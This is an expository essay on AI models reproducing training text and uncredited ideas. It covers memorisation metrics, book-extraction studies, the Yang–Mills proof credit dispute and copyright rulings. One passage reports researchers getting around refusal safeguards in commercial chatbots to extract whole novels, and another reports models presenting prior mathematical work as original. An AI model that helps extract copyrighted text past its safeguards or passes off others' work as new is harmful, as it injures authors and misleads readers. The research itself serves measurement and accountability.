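Carl's explanation for the early laying shows why it helps to distinguish copyright infringement, misattribution and poor scholarship. The explanation raises no copyright problem, because copyright doesn't protect ideas, but it misleads readers about who discovered the effect of warm roofs. Carl also never checked whether anyone had explained early laying before, which would have been poor scholarship even if the chatbot's explanation had been new.

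In a 2026 commentary in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Mohammad Hosseini of Northwestern University and David Resnik of the US National Institutes of Health also hold users responsible. According to Northwestern University's *Policing Plagiarism of Ideas in Generative AI-Assisted Research Writing*, they think verbatim plagiarism is becoming less of an issue because chatbots easily rephrase text, while plagiarism of ideas remains an important concern. They want official definitions of research misconduct to explicitly include misconduct by people using AI tools.

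This could have serious consequences for someone like Carl, because a scientist found guilty of misconduct can lose a grant, a job or even a degree. Hosseini accepts that users may not know that a tool has plagiarised. It seems fair to blame Carl for not looking, but much less fair to punish him for a source that a careful search would have missed.

How much a search would find depends on what the model has reused. Earp and colleagues suggest searching with plagiarism checkers, ordinary literature reviews and AI search tools. A checker that matches words would probably flag Carl's three harmless background sentences and miss the finding about warm roofs. Carl would have a good chance of discovering that finding if he searched the literature on gulls and laying dates. All of these methods might miss Smith's half-forgotten paper, in which case Smith would get no credit even though the user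 had done everything Lemley and Ouellette ask.

Earp and colleagues compare this with advice from a senior colleague who read Smith decades ago and has forgotten where the idea came from. If the colleague wrongly presented the idea as original, we could partly blame the colleague. But it makes no sense to blame a language model, so they conclude that part of the responsibility disappears. They call this a "responsibility gap", a term they take from the philosopher Andreas Matthias.

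The gap may be narrower than they suggest. They say developers may have a duty to improve attribution, and First Proof's results indicate that developers could do more. If a company could get its system to cite properly at a reasonable cost and chose not to, it would be odd to say that no one was responsible for the missing citations.

Martin calls the model itself a plagiarist. He distinguishes two kinds of human plagiarism. People condemn the "competitive" kind, in which a writer takes credit from a rival. Hardly anyone objects to the "institutionalised" kind, such as when a politician reads out a speech by an unnamed assistant or the head of a laboratory signs every paper it produces. A model fits neither kind because it isn't seeking an advantage, so Martin calls what it does "automated plagiarism". He compares it to a speechwriter who has copied passages from someone else's speech, so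 that the politician who delivers them is plagiarising a plagiarist.

He argues that describing models by what they do is useful, without claiming that they have intentions. He borrows from actor-network theory, a school of sociology that counts even scallops and door-closers as participants in social life. Describing models this way suits evaluation, since a tester has to score an output without knowing whether someone like Carl will publish it. But a chatbot that explains why gulls lay early doesn't usually imply that it discovered this. It is clearer to say that the model has reused a source without credit, and to keep the word "plagiarism" for what people do with the result.

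Martin also cites studies from the 1980s by MacRoberts and MacRoberts, who found that citations capture only a small fraction of the influences on a scientific paper. People forget where they learned things and take much background knowledge for granted. Most human scientists would also fail a test that penalised a model for every uncredited idea, so any measure of idea-level reuse needs a human baseline.

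Replying to Lemley and Ouellette in *Aspirational Attribution*, Frye (2026) rejects any duty for authors to search for the sources of AI-generated ideas. He thinks attribution should be voluntary, and sees no point in making authors search when readers could run the same searches. He also calls AI models "machines for reproducing conventional wisdom", and says that if a model produces an idea, we should assume that nobody owns it.

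Readers could search for themselves, but one search by the author would save all of them the trouble. Frye's presumption about conventional wisdom is probably right for a lot of chatbot text, and Earp and colleagues agree that much of what models write is generic. Frye is also right to warn that scholars "are inclined to see their ideas everywhere they look", which is a reason not to let supposed victims decide their own cases. But his presumption doesn't hold for research in which a model relies on methods that only a few specialists understand.

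### The Yang–Mills proof

Yang–Mills theory is part of the Standard Model of particle physics and describes, among other things, how particles called gluons bind quarks together. Physicists had used it for decades without a proof that it was mathematically consistent. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced that the company's AI had found such a proof. This is half of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each problem.

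OpenAI asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" for the result. The committee, chaired by the physicist David Gross, published its fourth statement on 25 November. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) report that the theorem OpenAI first offered was slightly too weak to establish the claim, so they devised stronger tests, which the submission passed. They add that "the earlier work on which the construction rests is not properly credited", but don't say whose work they mean or how it should have been credited.

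An obvious candidate is Tadeusz Bałaban, a Polish mathematician and emeritus professor at Rutgers University. In the 1980s Bałaban published more than ten papers applying a set of methods to Yang–Mills theory, but he never completed the construction. Three days before the committee's statement, the mathematical physicist Wojciech Dybalski told the Polish science news service Nauka w Polsce (*Matematyk*, 2026) that these papers were very hard to read even for specialists. He had often heard people at conferences say that somebody should finish Bałaban's work, but nobody could. AI tools now seemed to have assembled the work into a whole and combined it with other methods to complete the construction. Dybalski thought that if anyone deserved the prize, it was Bałaban.

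This is far from conventional wisdom, as hardly anyone could follow the papers. Someone clearly deserves credit for them, even though a model was able to use them.

OpenAI said in its announcement that the work was based on Bałaban's approach, but an author can name a predecessor and still leave readers unsure which steps were in the earlier papers and which are new. Although OpenAI also described its manuscripts as "a form of raw research data", and nobody expects complete citations in raw data, it announced the results as "new discoveries" in the same post, which raises the question of how much was already known.

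Neither the committee nor Dybalski accuses OpenAI of copying sentences, so a test for matching words would not address this complaint, even though it concerns one of the most important scientific results of the year. Bouville's criterion is more useful. Fully crediting Bałaban would reduce the OpenAI model's share of the achievement, but the proof would still have merit, since specialists had been unable to finish the work for decades. By that criterion, the omission matters but is much less serious than Beth's theft.

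OpenAI had faced a similar complaint in August, when it published ten mathematical results from Astra, the model it was then developing. Howlett's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that one of the results, on how tightly balls can be packed in spaces of a thousand or more dimensions, depended on an argument from a 2016 paper by Steven Miller and a collaborator. The AI-generated proof presented this argument as original. Miller accuses OpenAI of deliberately disregarding earlier work.

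Another of the ten results combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a mathematician at Cambridge, says that OpenAI's mathematicians did their best to credit these ideas in the paper. But the company wrote in its press release that the problems had gone at least a decade without progress on the main result. OpenAI later corrected this claim. The most misleading claim was in the press release, so an evaluation of the model's output would not have caught it.

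### When the copied text is a novel, a song or a news story

Bouville left fiction and music out of his argument, but tests of regurgitation rely heavily on novels, song lyrics and news stories, where the wording is often much of the contribution. His argument is therefore no reason to dismiss the finding that a model can reproduce all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Pasting one of its chapters into a new novel without credit would be very serious by Bouville's criterion.

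Yet a reader who asks a chatbot for the opening of *Harry Potter* knows who wrote it. The complaint is about copyright and lost sales, because the reader gets part of the book without paying for it. Tests on famous novels can therefore detect copying that is important but usually isn't plagiarism.

A reworded chorus is no substitute for the song, but a two-sentence summary of a scandal that a reporter spent months uncovering may give readers most of what they wanted. *Generative AI's end-run around copyright won't be resolved by the courts* argues more generally that chatbots would harm the market for original works even if they only paraphrased, summarised or quoted the text they had memorised. Martin describes the same problem with AI search summaries, which often omit links to their sources or make them less prominent, and so reduce visits to websites. A low score for exact copying should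 therefore reassure a songwriter much more than a newspaper.

Results from famous novels may also not hold for scientific papers. Hardly any paper about gulls appears all over the internet, as *Harry Potter* does. A model that can recite the novel may never copy three sentences from an ecology journal, and its ability to recite the novel is little evidence of whether it would reuse the journal's findings.

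### Reasons to count exact words that have nothing to do with credit

A model can also do harm by repeating private information. Companies sometimes train models further on emails or customers' conversations, which may contain home addresses, bank details or passwords. A person whose address is revealed by a chatbot doesn't want to be cited, and adding their name would make the leak worse. Bouville's criterion doesn't help here, because it depends only on what the copier would have lost by citing properly.

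Exact wording matters for some private information. A password with one wrong character is usually useless, so it makes sense to test for exact matches. But revealing a patient's diagnosis does the same damage in any wording, and a model could pass an exact-match test while revealing it in a new sentence. Privacy testers therefore need to look for paraphrases too, for reasons unrelated to plagiarism.

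Exact matches are also useful as evidence. Once a tester has ruled out copying from the prompt, a long match can show an author that a developer trained a model on her work, even if the developer won't say so. It can also show that a test score is misleading, because a model that has memorised the answers to a published exam may do very well on it without being able to solve new problems of the same kind.

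## How exact and near-exact reproduction is measured

To test whether a language model has memorised a passage, researchers usually give it the beginning and check whether it writes the rest. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) used this test to measure memorisation on a large scale in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*. Some of the same researchers had earlier picked out about 600 memorised examples by hand from the output of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Those examples were enough to show that models memorise text, but not to estimate how much.

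### The prefix–suffix test

The test has four steps:

1. Take a passage from the training data, often 100 tokens long, and split it into an opening (the prefix) and a continuation (the suffix).
2. Give the model only the prefix.
3. Let the model write as many tokens as the suffix contains, taking the most likely token each time.
4. Compare the result with the suffix. The passage counts as extracted only if every token matches.

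Suppose the training data contains "My phone number is 555-6789". If the model completes "My phone number is" with the right digits, the number is extractable. The extraction rate is the share of tested passages that the model completes correctly in this way.

Carlini and colleagues ran the test on GPT-Neo, a family of freely available models trained on the Pile, a public collection of about 800 gigabytes of text. They used samples because testing every passage would have taken one graphics processor more than thirty years. The suffix was always 50 tokens, which averaged about 25 words in this collection.

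A model can also pass by guessing well, for example by continuing a list of consecutive numbers it has never seen. To estimate how often this happened, the researchers gave the same prefixes to GPT-2, which had not trained on the Pile. It completed about 6 per cent of them correctly, compared with 40 per cent for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. GPT-2's correct completions were mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases, so GPT-Neo must have memorised most of the passages it got right.

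The 40 per cent comes from a sample that deliberately included many passages that recur often in the data, so it does not estimate how much of the Pile the model had memorised. In a random sample, the largest model completed 7 per cent of passages when given a very long prefix, and the researchers estimated that it had memorised at least 1 per cent of the Pile.

Longer prefixes bring out more memorised text. In the sample with many repeated passages, the largest model completed 33 per cent of passages after a prefix of 50 tokens and 65 per cent after one of 450, although it had memorised the same text in both cases. An extraction rate therefore means little without the prefix length. According to *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026), the prefix–suffix test is still a common way to measure memorisation, and most studies give the model only the prefix, without the text that surrounded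 it in the original document.

The result also depends on what the tester compares the output with. The same sentence may appear in several documents and continue differently in each, so a model can copy one document while the tester checks another. When prompts came from passages that occurred about 100 times in the Pile, 15.8 per cent of the outputs matched the expected suffix, but 32.6 per cent matched text somewhere in the training data. Carlini and colleagues compared outputs only with the expected suffix for their main results because searching the whole collection took too much computation.

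### One try or many

The standard test gives the model one try, and a single token can decide the result. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, describe a passage for which a Pythia model produced the first 36 tokens of the suffix correctly. The correct next token was only the model's second choice, so the output diverged and the passage failed the test. But when the model chose at random among its most likely tokens, it had a 16.2 per cent chance of reproducing the entire suffix, so six or seven tries would probably have produced it at least once.

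Hayes and colleagues therefore measure the probability of an exact copy. If a passage has probability q of coming out exactly on one try, it has probability 1 − q of not doing so. Provided the tries are independent, the chance that all n of them fail is (1 − q)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one exact copy is:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each of the 50 tokens in a suffix has a probability of 0.95, the probability q of producing the whole suffix exactly in one try is about 0.077. The chance of at least one exact copy rises to 55 per cent with ten tries and 90 per cent with 29.

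If a model assigns a probability of 0.95 to each correct token in a 50-token suffix, it takes 29 tries to have a 90 per cent chance of producing at least one exact copy. Lowering the probability to 0.90 per token raises this to 446 tries. If the probability stays at 0.95 but the suffix doubles to 100 tokens, it takes 388 tries.

Instead of running all these tries, the tester can feed the complete passage through the model once, read off the probability it gave to each original token, and multiply the probabilities together. This takes about as much computing as the standard test, but it requires access to the model's probabilities, which companies often don't provide for their chatbots.

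A Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters had an extraction rate of 1.3 per cent in the standard test on 10,000 emails from the Enron collection, which was in its training data. With enough tries, the rate rose to 9.04 per cent. But the standard test can also overstate what a user would see in a few attempts. If an email counts only when it has at least an even chance of appearing within the allowed tries, the model needs more than 17 tries to reach 1.3 per cent.

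The choice of test can change which model looks worse. In the standard test, a Pythia model with one billion parameters reproduced more of the emails than a slightly larger GPT-Neo model. When Hayes and colleagues allowed repeated tries, GPT-Neo reproduced more, regardless of the number of tries, so a company that ran only the standard test would have wrongly picked GPT-Neo as the safer model.

Very little of the result can be explained by a model producing the emails by luck over many tries. Hayes and colleagues checked this with 10,000 emails that were not in the training data. Even with 500,000 tries, only 0.3 per cent of these had a 90 per cent chance of appearing, compared with 4.4 per cent of the Enron emails.

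### Measuring a whole book

An author can't learn much about her own book from an average over millions of passages. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) ran the probabilistic test along the full length of 200 books, using 14 models that anyone can download. They tested a 100-token passage from the start of each book, then moved ten characters forward and tested again, continuing through the book. *The Great Gatsby* needed about 27,000 of these overlapping tests.

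They then calculated how much of each book lay inside at least one suffix that the model would reproduce with a given probability. The table shows the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *Sandman Slim*.

| Model and book | At least 1% per try | At least 10% per try | At least 50% per try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, *Harry Potter* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 1 65B, *Harry Potter* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
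| Pythia 12B, *Harry Potter* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

Llama 3.1 70B can fairly be said to have memorised either 91 or 43 per cent of *Harry Potter*, depending on how likely it must be to reproduce a passage for that passage to count. The lower threshold, which gives 91 per cent, is better for finding out what the model contains, since even a 1 per cent chance of reproducing 50 exact tokens is far too high to be a coincidence. The higher threshold is closer to what a user would notice after one or two attempts.

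Averages almost completely hide these differences. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce only about 0.6 per cent of passages drawn at random from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books, yet it had memorised effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*. Most of the 200 books had less than 2 per cent of their text memorised.

Cooper and colleagues checked for false alarms partly by testing novels published in 2025, after the Llama models had finished training. In one of these, *Great Big Beautiful Life*, only the copyright notice and popular quotations exceeded their threshold. The most likely of the other passages had about a one in ten quadrillion chance of appearing.

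In another test, Phi 4, a Microsoft model that had not been trained on whole copyrighted books, could reproduce only four small parts of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. All four were famous quotations, including passages from the King James Bible and a line from a speech by Barack Obama, which Phi 4 had probably learned from websites.

*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) counts a score as evidence of memorisation only if it is higher than a threshold set using text from outside the training data. This seems better than choosing a round number without checking that it is high enough.

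To get these percentages, the tester had to supply the 50 tokens before each 50-token piece, and so already needed the book. The percentages therefore don't measure how easily somebody could get a free copy of it. Reproducing *Harry Potter* from its first few words was a separate and much harder test.

### Near misses

An exact-match test misses a copy that differs by a single comma. Carlini and colleagues examined passages that appeared thousands of times in the Pile but that their largest model had apparently not memorised. The model had completed many of them almost perfectly, with errors in characters that didn't affect the meaning.

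Testers can measure near-exact copying in several ways. The simplest is edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. The near-exact version of the gull sentence is eight word edits away from the original. The tester then sets a tolerance, such as five edits in 50 tokens, and counts anything within it as a copy.

Another measure is the longest common subsequence, the largest number of words that appear in both texts in the same order, with other words allowed in between. The original gull sentence has 30 words and the near-exact version has 26, and they share 24 in the same order. ROUGE-L, a score first developed to judge machine-written summaries, converts this count to a number between 0 and 1. One common version doubles the number of shared words and divides by the combined length of the two texts, which here gives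 48/56, or 0.86.

The table applies these measures to the three reworded gull sentences, ignoring punctuation and capital letters.

| Measure, compared with the original | Near-exact | Paraphrase | Idea only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest unbroken run of shared words | 14 | 2 | 1 |
| Longest common subsequence, in words | 24 | 7 | 1 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.86 | 0.28 | 0.04 |

The paraphrase shares seven words with the original in the same order, but three of them are "their", "on" and "the", and any two sentences about gulls on cliffs would probably share a few. A tester who lowered the threshold to catch the paraphrase would also catch sentences unrelated to the source. These measures are good at finding small changes but become unreliable once someone has rewritten the sentence.

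Near misses create a practical problem for probabilistic tests because each passage has so many of them. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more than a trillion ways to change at most two tokens in a 50-token passage, and the tester needs the total probability of all the resulting versions. Estimating that total by sampling text from the model can take about 100,000 samples per passage.

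Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, found a way to estimate the risk of near-verbatim copying with less computation. Their program follows a small number of the most likely continuations at once, keeps those that stay close to the original, and adds up their probabilities. The total is a minimum, since the program may miss some near copies, but computing it takes only about as much computation as 20 attempts.

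The 13-billion-parameter version of the first Llama model had a 14 per cent chance of reproducing one passage from *The Great Gatsby* exactly. Counting two near-exact versions as well raised the chance to 36 per cent. The standard test would have missed the passage, because the output it checks was one of these near-exact versions.

Counting near misses raised the share of extractable Wikipedia passages for OLMo 2 32B, another freely available model, from 1.42 per cent to 2.57 per cent. Some passages had no chance of appearing exactly but more than an 85 per cent chance of appearing with small changes. A developer who relied on the exact test could therefore clear a model that usually reproduces a passage almost word for word when prompted.

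### Books from commercial chatbots

Chatbots are harder to test because they answer a prompt instead of continuing it, and because companies train them to refuse some requests for copyrighted text. In *Extracting books from production language models* (January 2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to recover 13 books from four commercial systems. They gave each system a short passage from the start of a book and asked it to continue word for word. If the answer was close enough to the original, they kept asking for more until the system refused, the text ended or they reached a preset limit.

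The researchers first had to get around safeguards in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, while a plain request was enough for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3.

The output could run to tens of thousands of words with passages missing or repeated, so neither an exact match nor a simple edit distance would work. Ahmed and colleagues used a procedure called block matching:

1. A program finds the longest run of words that appears in both the book and the output. It then searches the text on either side of that run in the same way, until it has a series of matching blocks in the right order.
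2. It joins neighbouring blocks if no more than two words separate them in either text, and discards any block that still has fewer than 20 matching words.
3. It joins the remaining blocks across gaps of up to ten words, and discards any with fewer than 100 matching words.
4. It adds up the matching words and divides by the length of the book.

In both rounds of joining, the gaps in the two texts must also be of similar length, so that the program doesn't join unrelated passages. In a passage from *Frankenstein*, small differences had split the match into six blocks. The program joined them into one 150-word stretch but counted only 141 words, leaving out the nine in the gaps.

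The table shows how much of each book the researchers recovered. A dash means that they didn't run the full procedure.

| Book | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 3 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 95.8% | 76.8% | 70.3% | 4.0% |
| *The Great Gatsby* | 97.5% | 9.4% | 14.8% | – |
| *1984* | 95.5% | 5.9% | 9.6% | 3.6% |
| *Frankenstein* | 94.3% | 2.4% | 1.5% | 2.0% |
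| *The Hobbit* | 70.2% | 5.2% | 7.2% | 2.0% |
| *Harry Potter and the Goblet of Fire* | 35.6% | 0% | <0.1% | <0.1% |
| *The Hunger Games* | 32.6% | 1.0% | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| *The Catcher in the Rye* | 10.1% | 1.0% | 3.5% | 0.7% |
| *A Game of Thrones* | 5.6% | 0.1% | 1.3% | <0.1% |
| *Beloved* | 2.0% | 0.4% | 0% | 0.1% |
| *The Da Vinci Code* | 0.8% | 0% | 0% | – |
| *Catch-22* | 0.1% | <0.1% | 0% | – |

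The first row gives the paper's main figures. The paper's appendix gives slightly lower ones for that book (92.3, 74.0, 69.0 and 3.9 per cent). None of the four systems got past the opening of the thirteenth book, *The Duchess War*, or of a novel published in July 2025, which the researchers included as a check because the systems were very unlikely to have trained on it.

The table can't be used to rank the four systems, because the researchers chose different settings for each one and most of the figures come from a single run. GPT-4.1 generally refused to continue after the first chapter, which partly explains its low scores. The researchers recovered more text when they started again at each chapter and retried after refusals. They had also picked mostly books that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorised, so a random selection of books would probably give much lower figures.

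Percentages can also make a large amount of copying look small. Grok 3 reproduced 1.3 per cent of *A Game of Thrones*, which is about 3,700 words. Among the examples the paper describes in detail, the longest single block was 9,070 words of *Harry Potter* from Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The study showed that commercial chatbots could contain entire books and that their safeguards didn't reliably stop them from reproducing the text. All four systems date from 2025, and companies have since replaced them with newer models, so the study doesn't measure how much a current system would reproduce.

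### What models copy in ordinary use

The Claude run for *Harry Potter* cost roughly $120, and few people spend that much to extract a novel from a chatbot. In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) studied how much training text models reproduce when nobody is trying to extract it. They gave models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta 3,696 everyday prompts, such as requests for a travel blog post, a film review or a tutorial on setting up a web server. The companies don't disclose their training data, so the researchers searched ten terabytes of web text for matches to the answers.

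The researchers counted every character in a string of at least 50 characters that appeared word for word online. By this measure, between 7 and 15 per cent of the average model's output already existed on the web, and rates were similar in logs of real conversations. If part of a string also appeared in the user's prompt, they subtracted that part from the string's length, so that a model wouldn't usually get a higher score for repeating the prompt.

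The rate depended heavily on the task. Encyclopedia articles averaged more than 27 per cent, while half of the short stories contained no matching string. The higher rate for encyclopedia articles makes sense, since there are few ways to write that a black hole is a region of space from which light can't escape.

To find out how much overlap is normal, Aerni and colleagues ran the same search on people's writing. They used stories and explanations from Reddit and film reviews from IMDb, all posted too recently to be in the web text or the models' training data. The median overlap was zero for people in each kind of writing, compared with as much as 7.5 per cent for models.

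The film reviews were an exception. Their median overlap was still zero, but the average was above 7 per cent because a few reviews had very large overlaps. The researchers found that, of the 135 reviews that were at least 80 per cent copied, 101 contained text from older IMDb reviews and 21 contained text from other websites. Some of the human baseline was plagiarism, so a tester who used the average without reading the reviews would have concluded that people copy about as much as models do.

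The baseline shows that models repeat existing strings more than people do, but this may be because they use more stock phrases rather than because they memorised each string. When Aerni and colleagues asked models to write news articles about real events, the overlap was almost twice as high for events before the models' training ended as for later ones. Stock phrases should be about equally common in both groups, which suggests that memorisation is a large part of the explanation.

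All of these models are from 2024 or earlier, and the web text searched ended in March 2022, so the search would have missed anything copied from a newer page.

### How length changes the answer

Almost every answer in Aerni and colleagues' study contained a matching string of 30 characters. Only about 2.5 per cent contained one of 100 characters, and about 0.01 per cent contained one of 1,000. The researchers could therefore have reported that nearly all answers contain copied text, or that almost none do, depending on the length they chose.

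Their minimum of 50 characters is about eight or nine words, close to the seven-word strings that Sorokina and colleagues used to search for plagiarism on arXiv. Matches of this length include both real copying and clichés. One matching string, "frequency of the microwaves matches the natural f", appears on only a handful of web pages. Another, "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse", is a phrase anybody might write.

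The other studies require much longer matches. A suffix of 50 tokens is about 38 words of ordinary English, and block matching requires at least 100 words. These minimums are sensible for researchers who want to be certain that a match isn't a coincidence, and Ahmed and colleagues say they could reasonably have used shorter ones. But a high minimum excludes shorter copied passages. Anna copied three sentences about noisy gulls, probably fewer than 100 words in total. A chatbot that did the same would score zero under block matching.

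The 15 per cent from ordinary use and the 0.6 per cent from Books3 are therefore not comparable, and they don't show that chatbots copy more when no one asks them to. The first is a share of the characters in an answer, with a low minimum length, while the second is a share of passages that a model would complete exactly, with a much higher minimum. Lemley and Cooper say there is no single answer to how much models memorise, partly because the measuring tools are imprecise. The answer would also depend on what the tester chose to count, even if the tools were perfect.

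It is best to report results at several match lengths, as Aerni and colleagues do, alongside the same measurements for human writing or unseen text. If a model and a person both frequently produce 30-character matches, but only the model produces 300-character ones, readers can see at what length the two start to differ.

### What a match leaves out

Even a long match doesn't show that the copied words had any value. Six of the nine longest strings in Aerni and colleagues' study contained computer code. Some of the code in their examples was boilerplate, which programmers write in much the same way every time, though other pieces were long and specific enough that chance was an unlikely explanation. A matching program gives 1,000 characters of server settings the same score as 1,000 characters of a poem, although the two are very different by Bouville's criterion.

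A match also doesn't show who first wrote the words. When a model reproduces the biblical passages that Coates quotes in *We Were Eight Years in Power*, the test counts them toward the total for his book. A tester could remove quotations first, but this would be a lot of work for a book with hundreds of them.

Discarding any string that appears in many places, much as Sorokina and colleagues did, would remove most clichés, copyright notices and famous quotations. But with language models, the filter could also remove text whose copying should be measured, such as the opening of *Harry Potter*, which appears on many websites. A count of web pages can't distinguish words that many people wrote independently from words that one person wrote and many people copied.

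The scores also ignore quotation marks and credit. Aerni and colleagues found that models often reproduced real quotations in news articles, such as a remark by the Spanish politician Mariano Rajoy. Some quotations had the right name attached and others had the wrong name or none, but all of them counted as copied text. A model that quoted accurately and named every speaker would score worse than one that reworded the same remarks and presented them as its own.

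Low scores can be just as misleading. GPT-4.1 scored close to zero for *A Game of Thrones*, but the excerpt of its output that Ahmed and colleagues print has George R. R. Martin's characters and a scene very like his, in mostly different words. In it, a gaunt, pale figure steps out of the trees, and the young knight Ser Waymar faces the Others alone and falls. The researchers noticed similar passages from all four systems but did not try to measure them.

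## How copyright law separates wording from ideas, and how matches were counted in court

GPT-4.1's loose retelling of the opening of George R. R. Martin's *A Game of Thrones* is hard to handle for both copyright lawyers and matching programs. Copyright protects an author's expression but leaves ideas and facts free for anyone to use, and it isn't obvious whether a retold scene copies the expression or only the ideas.

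### Why the law leaves ideas free

The US Copyright Act does not protect ideas, methods, concepts or discoveries, however original they are. The Supreme Court applied the same principle long before the current Act, in *Baker v. Selden* (1879), a case about a book that explained a new system of bookkeeping. The author's widow sued a man who was selling account books laid out for a similar system. The Court held that the copyright covered the explanation but not the system itself, which only a patent could protect.

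Copyright doesn't protect facts either, even if someone worked hard to collect them. In *Feist Publications v. Rural Telephone Service* (1991), the Court allowed a publisher to copy names and numbers from a telephone company's directory. It said that copyright exists to promote knowledge rather than to reward effort, and encourages people to "build freely upon the ideas and information conveyed by a work". Microsoft's *Memorandum of Law In Support Of Motion For Summary Judgment* (2026) quotes this line to defend training AI models on books.

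Beth, who stole the finding about warm roofs and wrote it up in her own words, has therefore not infringed copyright. Anna might have, because she copied three sentences. This is close to the reverse of Bouville's ranking, although a lawsuit over three sentences of background is unlikely, and an American court might well excuse the copying as fair use. Courts also refuse to protect wording when there are only a few ways to state an idea. This rule would probably exclude some of the matches that Aerni and colleagues found in encyclopedia articles, so judges can discount trivial overlaps, which a matching program can't do.

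The rankings differ partly because the remedies differ. A copyright owner can stop other people from publishing, or make them pay. If the scientist who discovered the effect of warm roofs had that power over her finding, ecologists would need her permission to build on it, and then her heirs' permission for seventy years after her death. Beth would need only one line to credit her. It makes sense to require credit for far more things than permission, so breaking no copyright law isn't evidence that Beth's theft was minor.

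### Plots, characters and summaries

If copyright covered only exact words, anyone could avoid it by changing a few of them. Courts therefore protect more of a story than its wording, but they have never agreed on exactly how much more.

In *Nichols v. Universal Pictures* (1930), a playwright sued the makers of a film that had the same premise as the play, in which the children of a Jewish family and an Irish family marry. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a play can be described in more or less detail, from a full account of its incidents to a bare statement of its subject, and that at some point the description contains only ideas. He wrote, "Nobody has ever been able to fix that boundary, and nobody ever can." The playwright lost because the film had taken only ideas.

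The same appeals court later ruled on a book of trivia questions about the sitcom *Seinfeld*, in *Castle Rock v. Carol Publishing* (1998). The publisher argued that the book contained only facts about the show. The court said they were not facts in the ordinary sense, because the show's writers had made them up.

This puts novelists and reporters in very different positions. Judge Sidney Stein, of the federal court in Manhattan, is handling a group of lawsuits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft, and has considered summaries of both kinds of work. According to OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), he rejected the publishers' claim that OpenAI's models infringe copyright by summarising the facts in their articles in a 2025 opinion. He wrote that two works aren't similar enough to infringe if they share only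 "general or underlying facts and ideas, which are not copyrightable".

The authors did better in October 2025, when Stein refused to dismiss their claim that ChatGPT's outputs infringed copyright. OpenAI had complained that they were broadening their case, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Seeks to Toss Claims it Says Broadened Merged AI Suits* (2025). Stein thought a reasonable jury could find that one output, a summary of *A Game of Thrones*, was substantially similar to the novel because it repeated the plot, characters and themes. The summary did not have to share a sentence with the book for the claim to survive. He was deciding only whether the claim could go ahead, and left fair use for later.

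The two rulings are consistent because a reporter who uncovers a bribe can't own that fact, while the execution of Ned Stark is an event Martin invented. But by Bouville's criterion, the reporter may have the stronger complaint, because the discovery can be most of what a news story contributes.

### Whether the model itself is a copy

Courts also have to decide whether a model's weights are a copy of a work even when nobody is asking the model for that work. Two European courts gave opposite answers in November 2025.

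ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics of nine German songs in response to simple prompts, and the Munich Regional Court held that these outputs infringed copyright. According to Lemley and Cooper, the court also held that ChatGPT itself contained a copy of the lyrics. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the English High Court held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs, because it did not store them.

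The Munich and English courts disagree less than they seem to. The Munich court had seen the model reproduce the lyrics, but the English judge did not have to rule on any reproduced photographs because Getty had dropped its claims about outputs before the trial ended.

Lemley and Cooper say that American courts haven't yet faced the question of whether a model contains a copy of a work. They think judges applying current law will most likely take a functional approach and find that it does only if the work is straightforward to extract in outputs, though they consider this result unsatisfying as policy. Lemley has represented Meta, Anthropic and Stability AI in copyright cases, though he had no clients as of July 2026.

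Under this test, Llama 3.1 70B would contain a copy of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, since it wrote out the whole book from a short snippet, but not of *Sandman Slim*. Many cases would be less clear. A court would have to decide whether a passage that usually takes 400 tries to produce is still straightforward to extract, so a threshold that researchers choose for convenience could determine whether a model is legal. The test also covers only a work's text, so a model that had learned every finding in an ecology journal but could reproduce none of the articles would contain no copies.

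### What the experts found in real conversations

In early September 2026, both sides asked Stein for summary judgment, which decides points without a trial when the facts aren't really in dispute. OpenAI and Microsoft argue that training on books and articles is fair use, an exception that depends partly on why someone copied a work and whether the copying harms its market. They cite the rarity of regurgitation as evidence that people don't use chatbots as a substitute for the originals. OpenAI's memorandum quoted above covers news articles, and a separate OpenAI memorandum with the same title (2026) covers books.

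Experts for both sides had searched logs of real conversations for text from the plaintiffs' works. Copilot, in the table, is Microsoft's chatbot.

| Expert hired by | Sample | What counted as a match | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 20 million ChatGPT conversations | Verbatim text from news articles; minimum length not stated | 24 instances (0.00012%) | OpenAI |
| OpenAI | 95 million outputs from 20 million ChatGPT conversations | Verbatim or near-verbatim text from 212 books; minimum length not stated | 14 instances (0.00007%) | OpenAI |
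| The authors | 108 million ChatGPT conversations | Text from the books; minimum length not stated | 31 instances (0.00003%) | OpenAI |
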